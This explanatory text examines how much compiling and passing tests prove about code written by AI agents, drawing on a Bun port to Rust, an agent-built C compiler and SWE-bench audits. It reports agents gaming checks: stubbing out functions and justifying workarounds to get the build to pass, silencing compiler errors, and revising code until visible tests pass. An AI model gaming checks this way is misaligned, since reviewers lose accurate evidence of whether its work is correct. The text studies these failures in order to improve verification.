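Suppose a model writes 200 programs, with one attempt at each. Half are correct, and 20 of the 100 wrong ones compile. A program that compiles therefore has a 100/120, or 83%, chance of being correct. Now suppose the model can rewrite each program that fails to compile up to nine times. Each rewrite has the same one-in-five chance of compiling, but none is correct. The share of wrong programs that eventually compile rises to $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The probability that a compiling program is correct falls to 100/189, or 53%, barely above the 50% a reviewer would have assumed without running the compiler.

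Substantive rewrites make some programs correct, as they did in *CRUST-Bench*, so agents should be free to revise and rebuild their code. The improvement is reflected in the agent's success rate on similar tasks, which a reviewer can look up. Knowing that the final code compiles barely raises the probability of correctness above that rate, because it multiplies the probability by $1/P(\text{compiles})$, which is close to 1 because nearly everything an agent hands over compiles. A reviewer can learn more from a log of the earlier builds, since code that compiled at the first attempt was not revised until it passed.

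The compiler's guarantees are no weaker when an agent builds the code many times. If a change contains only safe Rust and the other conditions of Rust's guarantee hold, the change can't cause a use after free, even if the agent needed fifty builds to finish it.

### Edits that silence the compiler

The quickest way to remove a compile error is often not what the task needs. In an earlier example, the borrow checker rejected a program that pushed a number to a vector while holding a reference to the first item. This version compiles:

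```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.clone().push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

The third line copies the vector, adds 4 to the copy and throws the copy away, so `v` still has three items. The compiler only warns that `v` no longer needs to be mutable. An agent could also hide the reference from the borrow checker:

```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = unsafe { &*v.as_ptr() };
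v.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

Because `as_ptr` returns a raw pointer, the program compiles and can read freed memory, just like the C++ version.

The table lists these and other edits that remove an error or a warning without solving the problem behind it.

| Edit | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | `todo!()`, or a constant of the right type | The function doesn't do its job |
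| Needless clone | `v.clone().push(4)` | The program changes a copy, or just wastes memory |
| `unwrap` | `ages.get("Ben").unwrap()` | The program panics if the value is missing |
| Discarded error | `let _ = save(&file);` | The program carries on as if it had saved the file |
| Unsafe block | `unsafe { &*v.as_ptr() }` | Undefined behaviour |
| Suppressed lint | `#[allow(overflowing_literals)]` before `let b: u8 = 300;` | `b` is 44 |
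| Code left out of the build | `#[cfg(any())]` before a function | The compiler skips the function |

Each of these edits can be legitimate. For example, a program may reasonably ignore an error when it deletes a temporary file. A text search can list most of these edits, but somebody has to decide whether each one is justified, and no search will show that a constant has replaced a calculation.

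### Porting Bun to Rust

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes agents making such edits in a very large project. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, installs packages and runs tests. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Its bugs included many uses after free, double frees and leaks, so Sumner, who created Bun, had Claude agents translate it into Rust, which took 11 days. Anthropic develops Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this isn't an independent account, but he reports mistakes as well as successes.

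The agents first translated all 1,448 Zig files without compiling anything. Sumner then had them reorganise the code into about 100 packages, and `cargo check` reported about 16,000 errors, which he used as a list of tasks for 64 agents working at once. When he asked them to make all the packages compile, they began stubbing out functions that had errors and writing long comments explaining why their workarounds were acceptable. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that the problem stopped within a few hours.

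Getting the Bun port to behave correctly took much longer than getting it to compile. The code passed `cargo check` early, but the full build then failed with linker errors, and once the agents had fixed those, Bun panicked as soon as it started. The first run on the project's build servers had 972 failing test files, which fell to 23 over the next two days. The commits that fixed the compile errors date from 6 May, and Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after the tests had passed on all six platforms.

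Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which were written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged against the Rust version. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million assertions. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked by hand that they were running.

He also had at least two agents review each piece of code. They saw the diff but not the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. One of the bugs they caught, in simplified form, was:

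```rust
Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(on_pipe_close);   // a C library finishes this later
}                                // pipe releases its memory here
```

The variable `pipe` owns a block of memory. The call to `close` gives the block's address to libuv, a C library. Libuv closes the pipe shortly afterwards and then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the block. But Rust has already freed the block at the closing brace, so libuv uses freed memory and the callback frees the block a second time. The compiler accepted this code because it can't check what libuv does with the address. The fix was to leak the block deliberately on the Rust side and let the callback free it.

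The port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning faults that the Zig version didn't have. One came from a line that checked the result of adding a file to a list:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

Zig's `assert` always evaluates its argument, but Rust removes the equivalent `debug_assert!`, along with everything inside it, from release builds. Debug builds therefore worked, but the released program never added the file.

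Another regression came from a block size that one agent had set to 64, with a comment marking it as a placeholder until a later phase. This allowed only 270,272 long file names, fewer than some real projects needed, while the correct value would have allowed about 8.4 million. The code compiled, and it passed more than a million assertions because no test used enough files to reach the limit. The smaller limit also exposed an off-by-one mistake copied from the Zig code. Rust's bounds check turned that mistake into a panic, whereas the Zig build for macOS and Linux would have written past the end of the block.

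Sumner's team has fixed all 19. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, including one that leaked about 3 MB each time Bun's bundler ran. This supports his decision to move to a language with automatic clean-up. But about 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, mostly for calls into C and C++ libraries, so Rust's guarantee depends on roughly 27,000 lines that the compiler can't fully check.

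The 19 regressions are only those that people had found by July. After the merge, the team ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times on generated inputs, which led to about 15 more proposed fixes. The port has also been tested in everyday use. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was running on the Rust version on users' machines.

### A C compiler written by agents

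Bun's agents had a working program to translate and a large test suite. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, Carlini describes a project that started from nothing, in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under \$20,000. The compiler, CCC, could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

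Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, since an agent with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. Building the kernel was hard to divide among 16 agents because they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as the oracle. His harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with CCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed the failure down to the files that CCC miscompiled.

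CCC still relied on GCC for part of the kernel's start-up code, failed to build some projects, and produced slower programs than GCC does with all optimisation switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but says he couldn't fully overcome the remaining limitations. He warns that when tests pass, people may assume the work is finished even though it seldom is.

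People outside Anthropic soon tried CCC on random C programs generated by Csmith and YARPGen, two compiler-testing tools. According to a report on the project's GitHub page, CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. It built these programs without reporting an error, but they gave wrong results.

Regehr (2026), whose research group created both tools, investigated further and found 11 bugs, mostly in the handling of integer types. In one, CCC worked out which branch a program would take using a constant's original value, even when the constant had been converted to another type. But converting 300 to an 8-bit type gives 44, so the program could take the wrong branch. The Rust compiler could not detect this because CCC's own code was well typed, and the error was in how that code implemented C's conversion rules.

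Regehr gave each bug to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a short failing program. After the 11 fixes, testing with about 200,000 programs from each tool revealed no further miscompilations.

Lattner (2026), who created the C compiler Clang, argued in *The Claude C Compiler* that some of CCC's design choices looked like attempts to pass tests, and predicted that it wouldn't work well beyond its test suite. CCC did fail as soon as people used different tests. But Regehr points out that the small number of fixes suggests its design doesn't prevent it from handling C in general, at least for the parts of the language that the two tools generate. He expects more bugs in the other parts.

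A compiler also has to reject invalid programs. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that CCC misses many semantic errors in C code. A test suite made up only of valid programs can't reveal this, because a compiler can pass it without ever rejecting a program.

### Fixing issues in Rust projects

Most work on existing software involves smaller changes. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 34 popular Rust projects. An agent received the issue and the code, and its patch had to pass hidden tests written by the project's developers. The developers' own fixes changed 140 lines on average.

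The best existing combination, the OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 21.2% of the issues. These models date from early 2025 and newer ones would do much better, so the kinds of failure are more useful to know than the success rate.

OpenHands ran into about three compile errors per task. Across the agents, 43.7% of compile errors came from names or imports that the compiler couldn't find, and 32.6% from types and traits. Xiang and colleagues list 13 common errors, none of which involves moving or borrowing. The compiler mainly corrected the agents' mistakes about the project. These corrections help the agents write code that builds, but don't explain the issue they are trying to fix.

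The harder step was reproducing the issue, which means writing a test that fails in the way the issue describes. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for 55.5% of the tasks. Of its failures, only 12% were tests that didn't compile, over half came from problems with dependencies or project settings, and 35.5% were tests that didn't exercise the reported behaviour.

Irrelevant tests of this kind affected roughly 16% of all tasks (35.5% of 44.5%). They are particularly misleading because an agent can see one pass after its change and conclude that it has fixed the bug. Relevant tests were valuable, though. When Xiang and colleagues removed the reproduction step, the share of issues solved fell by 42%. They then built an agent that sets up a clean project for the reproduction test and can trace which functions run, and it solved 28.6% of the issues with the same model.

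### Testing the tests

If compiling is weak evidence, how much can a reviewer rely on tests? The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects. A patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests that check whether it fixes the issue and preserves behaviour that already worked.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. These four didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written patches.

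That figure shows how much reviewers' judgements vary, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, adjusted for it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

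Some rejections were for code quality, such as not following the project's conventions. But many were for functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The tests therefore missed wrong behaviour as well as poor style. This agrees with the audit by Ma and colleagues, in which about a third of the repairs that passed all their hidden tests behaved differently from the official fixes on some input.

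METR doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also couldn't run the tests, and may have recognised some of the human patches.

Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress well, because of its test design and because models may have seen the tasks during training (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

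The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, since the problems that models usually solve are less likely to have such tests. But 59.4% of 138 problems is about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, even if all the others are sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed, but in September 2026 it rated the benchmark "Flawed".

METR's maintainers found much less of this. They reviewed patches that had failed tests for 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. The two results are compatible, because a patch can be wrong even when the test it failed is unfair. METR's sample was also small and covered only three projects.

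Agents increasingly write tests as well as code. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. Of these tests, 19.7% failed to compile or run successfully, and 15.6% of those failures were tests that expected the wrong result.

The researchers then examined which inputs the working tests used. For each function, they listed values that a careful tester would try, such as an empty list or a negative number.

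| Input | Share of relevant cases that the tests covered |
|---|---|
| True and false | over 93% |
| Empty values | 38.8% |
| Null | 34.8% |
| Negative numbers | 23.8% |

Error-handling code had even less protection. Shi and colleagues altered parts of each function to see whether the tests would detect the changes. For `catch` blocks, which run when something goes wrong, the average score was 0.1 out of 1. Tests written by people also concentrate on ordinary inputs. But if one model writes both the function and its tests, it may miss the same case in both, such as an empty list.

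Such tests can also enforce a mistake. If `max(a, b)` always returns `a`, a model that reads its body might write a test that expects `max(3, 7)` to be 3. That test passes on the broken function and will fail when somebody fixes it.

### A hypothetical acceptance calculation

Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches, of which 950 compile and 600 are correct. Every correct patch compiles, so 350 of the patches that compile are wrong.

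If a team accepts every patch that compiles, 350 of the patches it accepts, or 37%, are wrong. If it also requires patches to pass a test suite, and the suite passes every correct patch and 30% of the wrong ones, the team accepts 705 patches, of which 105, or 15%, are wrong.

More generally, if $c$ patches are correct, $w$ are wrong but compile, and the suite passes a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is

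$$\frac{fw}{c + fw}.$$

To bring the share of accepted patches that are wrong below 5%, the suite would have to reject about 91% of the wrong patches instead of 70%. The result also depends on the agent. If 900 of the 950 compiling patches were correct, the build alone would let through only 50 wrong ones, about 5% of the patches accepted. A team that moves to a weaker agent, or gives the same agent harder tasks, can accept many more wrong patches with the same checks.

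The calculation assumes that the agent doesn't see the tests. If it does, it can keep editing until they pass, just as it does with the compiler. The suite rejected 245 wrong patches that compile. Suppose the agent revises them so that 100 become correct and another 100 pass the tests but are still wrong. The team would then accept 905 patches, of which 205 are wrong. It would gain 100 correct patches, but the share of accepted patches that are wrong would rise from 15% to 23%. Only tests that the agent hasn't seen can distinguish the correct revisions from the wrong ones that pass.

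### What to record

An evaluator who wants to know how far to trust a change, or an agent, needs more than the final result of the build. Six records cover the failures in these projects:

- Build. Record the command, the compiler version and which optional features were on, along with the number of failed builds before the last one. Running the tests on a release build as well as a debug build could have caught Bun's missing `insert_stale` call.
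- Unsafe code and suppressions. Count the unsafe blocks, stubs, calls to `unwrap`, discarded errors, suppressed lints and exclusions from the build that the diff adds. The agent should give a reason for each, which a reviewer can then check.
- Changes to tests. List every test that the agent deleted, skipped or weakened, and every expected value it changed. Running the old tests against the new code shows whether the agent changed a test to fit its patch.
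- Held-out results. Somebody other than the agent should supply these tests, or a reference program can supply the answers, as GCC did for CCC. If the agent sees a failure and revises its code, that test is no longer held out.
- Planted-bug score. Planting bugs in the lines that the agent changed gives a rough estimate of $f$, the share of wrong patches that the tests let through. It would also expose a reproduction test that never runs the relevant code.
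- Review. Record who reviewed the change, what they could see and why they accepted or rejected it. METR's distinction between functional errors, damage to other code and poor quality is useful here, because better tests can reduce the first two but not the third.

A program can easily collect the first three for every change. Held-out tests, planted bugs and human review take more effort, so a team might concentrate them on changes that add unsafe code, alter tests or affect parts of the program where a mistake would have serious consequences.
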